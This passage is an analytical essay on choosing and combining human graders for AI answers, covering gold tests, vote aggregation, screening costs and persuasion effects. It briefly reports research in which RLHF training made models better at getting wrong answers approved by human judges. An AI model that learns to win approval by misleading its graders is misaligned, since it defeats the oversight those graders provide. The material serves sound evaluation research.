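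Many real tests are far shorter. *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (2024) describes a study of AI-written summaries that admitted people who got at least six of seven questions right. Someone guessing at random would pass such a test 6% of the time, a grader who is right 80% of the time would pass 58% of the time, and one who is right 90% of the time would pass 85% of the time. The test therefore keeps out most guessers but is a poor way to find the best graders. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), researchers tested 15 people per language on 15 AI answers, kept the six most accurate, and then chose three of those based on how long they had taken.

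A short test leaves even a single reviewer's agreement rate very uncertain. In *One note in three* (2026), a physician graded the severity of 20 facts and agreed with two AI models' earlier verdict on 14. The 95% interval for the true agreement rate is 48% to 86%.

The winners of a short test will also regress towards the mean. Suppose the graders in a pool are right 75% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Someone who scores 95% on 25 items will probably be right about 87% of the time in later work. If the same score came from 100 items, the best estimate of their later accuracy would be 92%.

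### How much graders differ, and for how long

Graders can differ greatly in accuracy. In *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*, Hasan, Duhaime and Trueblood (2024) analysed the work of 315 people who used a phone app to sort pictures of skin lesions into seven types. Laboratory tests, follow-up visits or expert consensus had established the right answers. The average person was right on 43% of the test images, but the middle half of the group ranged from 24% to 61%.

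People's own claims of expertise may not reveal these differences. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared how well people judged whether "they" meant one person or several. Online workers who called themselves experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, other online workers 69.0%, and local students, for whom English was a second language, 80.8%. The recruitment site may have poorly explained what it meant by expertise, but a short test would have avoided the problem.

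*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) provides the best evidence that differences between people last. It studied workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk over three to nine months. In one job, which closely resembled grading, workers judged whether answers to questions about pictures were correct. Among the 177 people who completed at least 100 batches, agreement with the majority averaged 88.1% at the start and 89.0% at the end. An individual's rate changed by about 3 points on average.

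In another job, people wrote the questions and answers themselves. Each person's accuracy on their first five batches, or about 70 question-and-answer pairs, predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 points. Assuming everyone had average accuracy gave an error of 6.9 points.

The workers' accuracy looks more stable than forecasting skill, but the work was simple and the prediction test covered only workers who stayed for at least 200 batches. The researchers also scored most of the work by majority vote, so a worker who shared the crowd's mistakes would have looked accurate. They checked 1,000 of the majority's verdicts by hand and agreed with 98.2%, which suggests that such mistakes were rare on these tasks.

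Hata and colleagues then tested whether stricter standards make people more careful. They randomly required workers to get either 70% or 96% of recent gold items right, and used 11,290 different items so that nobody could memorise them. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. But of the 267 workers who faced the higher standard and could see their scores, 200 stopped once they fell below it. These results support selecting graders over trying to raise everyone's accuracy with a threshold, at least for easy judgements.

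### Majority votes and shared mistakes

Suppose that every AI answer is either right or wrong and that graders err independently. A majority of three graders who are each right 90% of the time gives the right verdict if at least two of them do:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

Nine graders who are right 75% of the time reach 95.1%. They almost match the smaller panel, but need three times as many judgements.

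The result changes if all nine make the same mistake on one item in ten. Extra votes then cannot raise the panel's accuracy above 90%. If each grader is still right 75% of the time on the other items, the majority is right on 0.9 × 95.1%, or 85.6%, of all items. But the shared mistakes also lower each grader's overall accuracy to 67.5%. The table keeps individual accuracy fixed to show the effect of shared mistakes alone.

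| Panel | Items on which all share a mistake | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Three graders at 90% | None | 97.2% |
| Three graders at 90% | 1 in 20 | 94.2% |
| Three graders at 90% | 1 in 10 | 90.0% |
| Nine graders at 75% | None | 95.1% |
| Nine graders at 75% | 1 in 10 | 89.2% |

If the selected graders make mistakes on the same items as everyone else, their lead almost disappears. A good gold test should therefore include plausible wrong answers that fool most people, to identify the graders who avoid common mistakes.

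People in real crowds share errors. In the skin lesion data, one randomly chosen judgement per image was right 56.9% of the time. Combining eight raised accuracy to 74.9%, and combining all 21 to 25 raised it to only 78.2%. If errors had been independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers, 24 votes would almost always have given the right one. Some of the shortfall arises because a picture alone does not always show what a lesion is.

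Recalibrating graders' probabilities can improve a panel's accuracy without selecting better graders. In an experiment in *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, a crowd's labels for images were 88.3% accurate whether people gave a plain verdict or a probability. Recalibrating the probabilities raised accuracy to 96.7%, so most of the crowd's errors came from a bias that a formula could correct.

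The case for selecting a small elite is weakest where the task is clear and ordinary graders already do it well. *Working with a new kind of team* reports on Cochrane Crowd, a large crowd that identifies randomised trials among research records. On 6,041 records that experts had also classified, the crowd missed four trials and wrongly accepted 58 other records. It classified about 99% of the trials and about 99% of the other records correctly, so a small elite could improve little on it.

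### What agreement among expert graders shows

Published evaluations of AI systems usually report how often graders agree, not how often they are right. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 judges who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it, and these judges marked 5,062 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs had two judges each, who agreed on 90.4% of them.

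If each judge is wrong with probability p, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

This gives p = 5%. But if both judges overlook the same flaw on one proof in twenty, 90.4% agreement implies that each judge is wrong about 10% of the time. The assumption matters because Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose when one judge had overlooked an error in the proof, and both judges could easily miss a well-hidden one. Testing the judges on gold proofs with known flaws would measure how often they miss the same error.

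Medical evaluations show much lower agreement on some tasks. HealthBench is a set of medical questions with scoring criteria written by physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) rechecked 3,000 of its graded examples using an agreement measure on which 1 is perfect. Physicians scored 0.681 with one another, while the AI model GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 with physicians. When qualified people disagree this often, the organisers may not have answers certain enough to use as gold.

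Averaging ratings from several experts can hide how unreliable each expert is. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts rated treatment plans from doctors and AI models. The reliability of their average rating ranged from 0.75 for instructions on using the medicine to 0.94 for the Western diagnosis. The standard formula for adding raters implies that a single expert's reliability was only about 0.37 for the instructions and 0.76 for the diagnosis.

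*ClinConsensus* (2026) is much larger, with 135 physicians in its expert pool and 82,500 decisions on which two separate groups can be compared. But it measures agreement between the groups rather than individual accuracy, so it cannot show which physicians an organisation should keep.

High agreement among graders doesn't prove that they are accurate. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, screened 200 online workers to find people who could judge summaries. The selected workers' agreement with one another was 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.08 for unscreened workers. On a sample of 50 questions, the selected workers' ratings had a correlation of 0.03 with experts' ratings, with a 95% interval from −0.61 to 0.65. That interval is too wide to tell whether the selected workers were correct, so the study shows only that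 screening produced consistent graders.

### Selected graders against larger groups

Two studies compare selected graders with larger groups on questions with known answers, although neither used AI answers. In *Cheaper and Better*, Li and Liu (2015) used three datasets: 31 people answering general knowledge questions, 35 deciding which Wikipedia page a term referred to, and 39 telling two species of bird apart. They ranked people by their performance on ten randomly chosen gold items and repeated this 100 times for each dataset. Their method chose fewer than ten people on average, and these small groups did as well as or better than much larger ones.

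The method gives each person a value that rises with their accuracy and falls with the uncertainty of their score. For yes/no items, it is

(2w − 1)² − 4w(1 − w)/(n − 1)

where w is the share of the n gold items that the person got right. With ten items, nine right gives a value of 0.60, eight gives 0.29 and seven gives 0.07. To rate a group, the method adds up its members' values and divides by the square root of their number. Three people with nine right score 1.04. Adding someone with eight right leaves the score almost unchanged, while adding someone with seven right lowers it to 0.93. The theory behind this assumes independent errors, so it may misjudge people who make unusual mistakes.

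The skin lesion study is the closest parallel to GJP's comparison. For each test image, Hasan and colleagues took the people who had judged it, ranked them by their accuracy on separate gold images, and counted only the votes of the most accurate.

| Votes counted on each image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One chosen at random | 56.9% |
| Eight chosen at random | 74.9% |
| Everyone (21 to 25) | 78.2% |
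| The best person | 78.0% |
| The best seven | 80.3% |
| Everyone, weighted by accuracy on gold images | 79.6% |

The seven most accurate people beat the whole crowd by 2 points with less than a third of the votes, and beat a random group of about the same size by more than 5. The first gain is less certain because seven was identified as the best group size only after the results were known. Weighting everyone's votes by past accuracy achieved most of that gain without the need to choose a group size. Both gains may understate the value of selection in an untested pool, since the most accurate people in this one already did most of the work.

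Relying on the best person alone would have lowered accuracy from the whole crowd's 78.2% to 69.0%, averaged over the seven types of lesion so that rare ones counted as much as common ones. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, likewise found that combining radiologists' independent readings of mammograms beat even the best radiologist.

### Estimating each grader's error rates

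Graders also differ in how often they approve wrong answers and reject correct ones. The Dawid–Skene method uses these differences to estimate the right answers and each grader's error rates together. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), Dawid and Skene published the method in 1979 to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers.

The method describes each grader with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the person gives each verdict for each true answer. Suppose half of an AI system's answers are correct. Two lenient graders each approve 95% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, while a careful grader approves 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Both lenient graders approve an answer, and the careful one rejects it.

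- If the answer is correct, these verdicts have a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.090.
- If it is wrong, they have a probability of 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.238.

The chance that the answer is correct is therefore 0.090 ÷ (0.090 + 0.238), or about 28%. A majority vote would have accepted it.

The organisation does not need to know the error rates in advance. As *DAiSEE* (2016) sets out, the method works in four steps:

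1. Estimate the most likely answer to each item from the graders' verdicts.
2. Compare each grader's verdicts with those answers to estimate their error rates.
3. Use the error rates to estimate the answers again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates are low enough or a set number of rounds has passed.

This method works well only if its assumptions roughly hold. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) notes that it treats graders' behaviour as constant and their errors as independent, and *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes that it ignores differences in difficulty between items. If most graders share a mistake, step 1 treats the mistake as the truth and step 2 marks down the graders who were right.

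Gold items can reduce this danger by giving the method reliable starting values. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human-labelled examples this way before combining the verdicts of two AI classifiers.

Hasan and colleagues calculated each person's confusion matrix from gold images and reached 79.0%, slightly below the 79.6% from a single accuracy weight per person. With seven types of lesion, each matrix contains 42 error rates, too many to estimate well for most people. The method suits a panel that only approves or rejects answers better, because it needs two rates per grader. Li and Liu also found that the method became less accurate on the general knowledge questions once the group grew beyond about ten people, probably because weaker members distorted the estimates. It is therefore safer to use the method alongside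 selection than in place of it.

### The cost of screening

Zhang and colleagues paid $514 to test 200 people and found 12 who qualified, or about $43 each. Only eight of the 12 finished the next job within a week, which raises the cost to about $64 per working grader. A larger share of people pass some other tests. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) tested 230 people for a job marking errors in AI-written text, and 50 qualified, of whom 45 accepted the work.

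Screening is worth its cost only if it saves enough judgements. Suppose each judgement costs $1.20, the price *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* reports for about four minutes' work on a summary. If an organisation tests 100 people on 20 gold items each, then tests the best 20 people on 100 more, the 4,000 judgements cost $4,800. Preparing the 120 gold items at a hypothetical $20 each brings the total to $7,200.

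Using three selected graders instead of nine ordinary ones saves six judgements per item, or $7.20, so screening pays for itself after 1,000 items. If the selected graders earn twice as much, it takes 2,000 items. If they earn three times as much, there is no saving, and only better accuracy can justify the cost of screening. An organisation that would otherwise use five ordinary graders saves only two judgements per item at equal pay, so it needs 3,000 items to break even. However, those five graders would be right only 89.6% of the time if their errors were independent.

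Screening can take far longer to recover its cost when judgements are very cheap. The skin lesion project paid $1,750 in prizes for about 143,000 judgements, roughly 1.2 cents each. Three-quarters were on gold images, so measuring people's accuracy cost about $1,300. Counting seven votes per image instead of 24 would save 21 cents per image, so recovering that cost would take about 6,300 images, and the project had only 1,511 test images. However, the gold images also trained the participants, so the organisers would have needed some of them anyway.

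### A staffing procedure

The first four steps below have at least some support from grading. The last rests mainly on forecasting.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Test a wide pool on about 20 gold items and drop the weakest | Tested in grading, but mainly for finding careful or consistent workers |
| Test the rest on about 100 more, balanced between right and wrong answers | Early accuracy predicted later accuracy in online work; the length comes from the calculation above |
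| Have three of the best graders judge each item separately | Small selected groups did well on images and quizzes, but the choice of three is inferred |
| Hide gold items among the real ones | Tested as a way to reveal poor work |
| Repeat the screening and admit newcomers | Inferred from forecasting |

The panel should have more than three members so that the organisation can rotate them and replace people who leave. When graders' test scores differ by only a few points, the organisation can choose between them based on availability or on whether they make different mistakes.

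The best voting rule depends on whether it is worse to approve a wrong answer or reject a correct one. With three independent graders who are each right 90% of the time, a majority approves 97.2% of correct answers and 2.8% of wrong ones. Requiring all three to approve lowers these rates to 72.9% and 0.1%. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found the same trade-off with AI judges. Unanimity made approvals more trustworthy, while a majority missed fewer correct proofs.

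An organisation that already has a cheap crowd can reserve the panel for difficult items. In *A Virtual Reading Center Model Using Crowdsourcing to Grade Photographs for Trachoma*, untrained people checked photographs for signs of an eye disease, and only 205 of 1,150 images then needed a skilled grader. *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling* suggests sending experts the cases that split the crowd's votes. This approach saves money, but experts would never see an item on which the whole crowd had made the same mistake.

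Hata and colleagues argue that requesters can use fewer hidden checks for workers who have proved reliable, because the quality of their work hardly changes. Forecasters' rankings are much less stable, which is a reason to be more cautious about reducing checks when the work is difficult. If one item in ten is a hidden check, or "gold" item, a grader has answered 50 checks after 500 items. That is enough to notice a fall in accuracy from 90% to 70%, but not to 85%. The organisation also needs a steady supply of new gold items, since *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that workers can spot and flag repeated ones from a small pool.

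Newcomers can grade real items alongside the panel, with their votes left out until they have answered enough gold items. The app in *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* similarly lets anyone join but counts users' answers only after they get at least 83% of the gold images right. GJP refilled its elite groups each season. Neither project compared an open system with a closed panel, so the value of admitting newcomers is an inference.

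## Where graders differ from forecasters

GJP could score its forecasters on the questions it wanted to answer, because the outcomes later became known. An organisation that grades AI answers can rarely do this, because it hires graders to find out which answers are right. It has to test them on gold items, whose correct answers it already has, and assume they will do as well on the rest. Some differences between the two tasks strengthen the case for a small selected panel, and others weaken it.

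### Items whose answers nobody knows

Gold items may be easier than ordinary ones, because organisers can be most certain of the clearest answers. Liu and colleagues advise using items with highly certain answers, which makes scores more reliable but excludes many of the items on which graders are likely to differ most.

Organisers can create harder gold items by planting errors in sound work. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Every system missed the same seven, all of which Litvak had created by deleting information. People may also struggle with omissions, but organisers could not detect this with a gold set that contains only inserted mistakes. Litvak also notes that nobody knows how closely the planted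 errors resemble those in real papers.

Organisers can also settle difficult items with evidence that graders don't normally see. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test in which audits of AI-produced research were right 53.7% of the time when based on the manuscript alone, and 81.5% of the time when they also used records of how the AI did the work. Giving graders those records might improve accuracy more than replacing the graders would.

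The uncertainty about gold items weakens the conclusion that a track record identifies the best people. If gold scores barely predict performance on real items, a selected panel is hardly better than a random one, and a larger panel with equal votes is safer. An organisation can check this by having specialists thoroughly investigate a random sample of real items and comparing their findings with the graders' verdicts.

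### One judgement on an assigned item

GJP's elite forecasters revised their forecasts for months, while a grader usually judges an item once. The link between frequent updating and accuracy disappeared when researchers scored only people's first forecasts, so part of the elite's 21% advantage probably would not carry over to grading. But judging once also removes a weakness of small groups, whose forecasts can go out of date. Small teams of bots did best on Metaculus when it scored every forecast at a single moment. Judging once therefore favours a small panel, though the expected gain is smaller than in forecasting.

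Forecasters also chose their questions, while organisers assign items to graders. Random assignment makes graders' scores comparable, but it forces people to judge subjects they don't understand. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of AI-written university mathematics, avoided this by matching 48 experts to problems in fields where they had published. Dekoninck and colleagues let judges decline to grade a proof if they lacked the expertise or found it too convoluted. Both approaches need a broad pool of graders, even if only two or three judge each item. If graders can also decline gold items, organisers should compare graders only on items they all answered.

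### Verdicts without probabilities

Extremizing has no direct counterpart when graders only pass or fail an answer. Three graders who each think an answer is 70% likely to be right may all pass it, and so may three who are each 99% sure. Both votes are unanimous, so no formula can recover the graders' confidence from the votes alone.

Organisers can ask graders for probabilities instead, but they should be more cautious about extremizing them than GJP was. Graders of the same proof all read the same text, so their agreement adds little new evidence.

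Stated confidence can still help identify which items need another look. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two claims about an unfamiliar technology after two copies of an AI model had argued opposite sides. Accuracy was 61.3% overall and 75.0% for judgements made with at least 85% confidence, but only 27.6% of judgements were that confident. Weighting votes by confidence helped less, raising group accuracy from 62.5% to 65.3%. The percentages suggest there were 72 groups, which would make the difference only two decisions. A small panel could therefore settle the confident cases and send the others to more graders.

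Many graders score answers against a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain. A bad rubric misleads everyone who uses it. In *RubricBench* (2026), two people judged which of two AI answers was better on 100 items. They were right 92% of the time with rubrics written by people and 61% with rubrics written by an AI model. The same two people used both kinds of rubric, so the drop came from the rubrics. Selecting better graders or adding more would not reliably reverse it.

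### Wrong answers that persuade most people

Graders judge answers from AI systems that developers train to win people's approval, whereas the events forecasters predict are not shaped to look likely. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. People had a few minutes to judge each answer to a reading or programming task. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people approved wrong answers by 24.1% on reading and 18.3% on programming.

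Experts can also abandon a correct answer after seeing a wrong one from an AI. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources and let them change their own. When the doctors were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and because the doctors judged the sources themselves, finding the AI's answer convincing may have made its sources seem more supportive.

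A larger panel can make this kind of error worse. If each doctor independently gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 cases, a panel of three would accept the wrong answer by majority vote 72% of the time, and a panel of nine 83% of the time. A small panel is therefore better when wrong answers are persuasive, provided the organisation has tested its members on such answers.

Experience alone may not teach graders to resist persuasion. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss reasoning questions with an AI that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. For some students, the AI was wrong in all of the first four conversations. When nobody told these students the correct answers, the AI still persuaded 89% of them in the fifth conversation, compared with 90% when it had always been right.

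In a later experiment, the AI always argued for the wrong answer to the final question, which the student had already answered correctly with great confidence. Among students who had learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had previously been unhelpful persuaded them 21% of the time, and one that had been helpful persuaded them 67% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, which did not differ significantly. Forecasters get such feedback when events happen, but graders get it only if organisers reveal the answers to some gold items, which the organisers then cannot reuse.

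In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a more ordinary situation, with 192 people who knew that an AI model was usually but not always right. The questions covered law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Talking to the model raised people's accuracy, but they would have done better by always accepting its original answer. The doctors would also have done better by always accepting their AI system's answer, since the published counts imply that it was right in 87.5% of cases.

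| Experiment | Before AI help | After AI help | Always accepting the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues | 55% | 71% | 75% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| Jones and colleagues, final question of first experiment | 51% | 47% | 49% |
| Carro and colleagues, one AI adviser | 51% | 49% | About 50% |
| Carro and colleagues, AI debate | 41% | 58% | Not applicable |

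Medical students also struggle to catch AI errors. *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful* describes a survey in which final-year students judged ten answers from GPT-3.5, five of them wrong. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* reports that they were 56% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

The debate result suggests that graders benefit from seeing the case against an answer. Recchia and colleagues also found that reading arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, although it did not improve their accuracy overall. Doing more research is not a reliable substitute, because in their second study, people became more confident in the AI's answers after checking them online, even when those answers were wrong.

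### Graders who use AI and models that change

Graders who consult the same AI model are likely to share its mistakes. Nine graders who paste an answer into one chatbot and copy its verdict contribute only one opinion. Different AI models can also all be wrong about the same answer. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five models all gave full marks to 13 answers that a human marker had scored zero.

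Organisers may not notice when graders use AI. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human raters' suspicions about survey responses with automatic checks. Its figures imply that the checks flagged 35 participants, 11 of whom the raters judged to be genuine. The checks can also be wrong, so the number of missed cases is uncertain.

High agreement among graders can be a warning sign. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) found that people labelling ambiguous videos agreed more when they started from an AI's labels (0.67, against 0.62 without them, where 1 is perfect agreement). They may have become more careful, or the AI may have led them all towards the same answer.

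The kind of help an AI gives probably matters. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people given explanations relied more on an AI's predictions but were no more accurate. Dekoninck and colleagues gave their judges a list of possible flaws in each proof, without a verdict, and the judges said this helped them find errors. The judges' agreement with the AI's verdicts did not change significantly, which is reassuring but does not rule out bias on particular proofs.

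A grader's old record can also become less useful when the AI system changes. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, stress that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. A grader who is good at spotting one model's mistakes may miss its successor's subtler ones. In an example from *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), an AI grader built on o3 made mistakes on 28.9% of o3's proofs and 23.3% of Gemini's. None of the experiments with people tested whether the ranking of graders stays the same when the model changes.

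Better models also make graders less useful on average. Suppose a grader approves 95% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If half of the AI's answers are correct, the grader is right 82.5% of the time. If 95% are correct, the grader is right 93.8% of the time, which is worse than the 95% from approving everything, and 58% of the rejected answers are correct. The grader still catches 70% of the errors, so grading may be worthwhile if errors are serious and somebody rechecks the rejections. Rare errors can also be harder to catch, because people may stop looking for mistakes when a model is usually right, as *First, do NOHARM* (2025) warns.

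These changes weaken the case for a permanent elite and favour a small panel that the organisation retests on each new model, with newcomers ready to replace anyone whose accuracy falls.

### Discussion among graders

Discussion helps most when one grader notices something the others missed but can check, such as an error in a proof. That grader can point to the faulty line, which should settle the matter, whereas a vote without discussion could approve the proof two to one.

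Discussion helps less when graders have only opinions to exchange. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, groups of two to four people discussed their choices for up to ten minutes after reading the AI debate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. GJP's teams benefited from working together, but they could bring new information to a question for weeks, while the members of these groups had all read the same arguments.

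Pressure to agree can make a panel less accurate. Carro and colleagues also tested panels of three copies of one AI model that had to reach consensus. Judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for judges in the majority. Among panels in which most judges started with accurate background beliefs, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. In panels of seven judges built from different models that did not have to agree, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. AI judges may not behave like people, but the results suggest that a panel should have varied members and should not have to reach consensus.

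Discussion also makes agreement useless as a measure of accuracy. Two independent graders who are each right on 80% of pass/fail items agree on 68% of them. If they then talk until they agree on every item, the formula for independent judges would imply that they make no mistakes, even if they are still wrong on one item in five. *DeliChess* (2026) reports that when people were learning to label conversations about chess puzzles, their agreement with a reference rose from 65.4% to 92.3% after they had seen the reference. The paper warns against treating the 92.3% as independent agreement.

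Graders should therefore record a verdict before they talk, and organisers should calculate agreement from those first verdicts. The graders can then discuss only the items they disagree on. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, asks developers to state how they settle disagreements, because a majority vote can suppress legitimate dissent and a single adjudicator can have too much influence.

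### When accuracy is not the aim

Some grading is meant to measure what people want from an AI system, such as whether they prefer brief or detailed answers. A small elite is unsuited to this. Suppose 60% of users prefer brief answers and 40% prefer detailed ones. If the organisation treats the majority's choice as correct, graders who like brief answers will have the best records, and the selected panel will include nobody who represents the other 40%.

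Small random panels are also unreliable here. In 29% of panels of seven randomly chosen users, a majority would prefer detailed answers, which would reverse the true result. Estimating the split to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 370 randomly chosen users. Recruiting more volunteers would not fix the estimate if their preferences differed from those of the system's users.

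Experts tend to disagree more where taste matters more. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 chose the better report in each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written reports. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.50 for law and regulation, 0.48 for science and technology, 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. Some of this disagreement may come from carelessness, and the pool was too small to represent the public.

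### Grading AI forecasts after the events

Once the outcome is clear, a scoring rule can grade the forecast without a panel. The tournament needs human graders only when the outcome is unclear, for example, when the question's rules don't settle whether a clash at sea counts as a "lethal confrontation". Two people who read the rules independently, with a third to settle disagreements, may be enough, because the task is narrow and the evidence is public.

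Graders should not replace the score with their opinion of the forecast, because even a well-judged forecast of 4% looks wrong if the event happens. The quality of the written reasoning is not a good substitute either, since people's ratings of forecasters' explanations were only weakly related to accuracy. The choice between a small elite and a large crowd hardly matters for grading.

### Checking factual and mathematical answers

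Selecting a small panel makes most sense when answers are definitely right or wrong but hard to check. How hard they are to check depends on what graders must judge. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level mathematics, pairs of graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct but only 66.7% of the time on whether the proof contained faulty logic. A few graders can check final results with little effort, but finding faulty logic requires specialists whom the organisation has tested on flawed proofs.

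AI judges can do some of this work. Dekoninck and colleagues report that GPT-5 judged proofs with 90.8% accuracy, about as well as their human judges. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* found that the best cheap models matched leading ones on pass/fail decisions at 1% to 10% of the cost. However, *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that its automatic grader sometimes missed major logical errors and penalised correct but unconventional proofs. The grader may also have detected details that people overlooked, so people and AI judges can usefully check each other's grading.

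Proof assistants, which check every step of a proof by computer, reduce the human task further. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe an AI proof about the equations of fluid flow that the proof assistant Lean checked. Mathematicians still had to confirm that the statement in Lean matched the mathematical claim. Two or three specialists can do that, and a large crowd of non-specialists would add little.

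### Judging a long research report

A long report combines several kinds of grading. Graders agree much more when they look for specific content than when they judge overall quality.

| What people judged | Agreement (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|
| Whether AI reports contained specific knowledge | 0.84 |
| Which of two AI reports was better | 0.43 |
| Students' research proposals on 36 criteria | 0.20 |

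The first result comes from *DRBench Pro* (2026), the second from the study of preferences between reports, and the third from *Exposía* (2026). These results use different statistics, so only the broad pattern is meaningful. On the proposals, the two instructors agreed least about content, such as the motivation and methodology. Scores for whole answers can also differ widely, and in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), only 46.7% of pairs of human scores for business cases were within ten percentage points of each other.

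Narrow questions take a lot of work. *DRBench Pro* needed 3,695 decisions for 12 reports, about 308 each. Narrow questions also leave out anything the rubric's writer did not think of. But without them, graders may reward appearances. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to prefer dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible.

A larger and more varied group is better at finding errors in a report, because only one person needs to notice each error. Three reviewers who each find 30% of the errors independently will together find 66%, and ten will find 97%. In Litvak's test, the best AI system found 71 of the planted errors, but all the systems together found 93. Larger groups also raise more false alarms, which Litvak did not measure, so a small panel of specialists should check each suspected error before anyone counts it.

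The report's intended readers should judge whether it is useful. If they include engineers, lawyers and local officials, a panel chosen for its accuracy on factual questions could verify the claims but not identify which parts each group needs.
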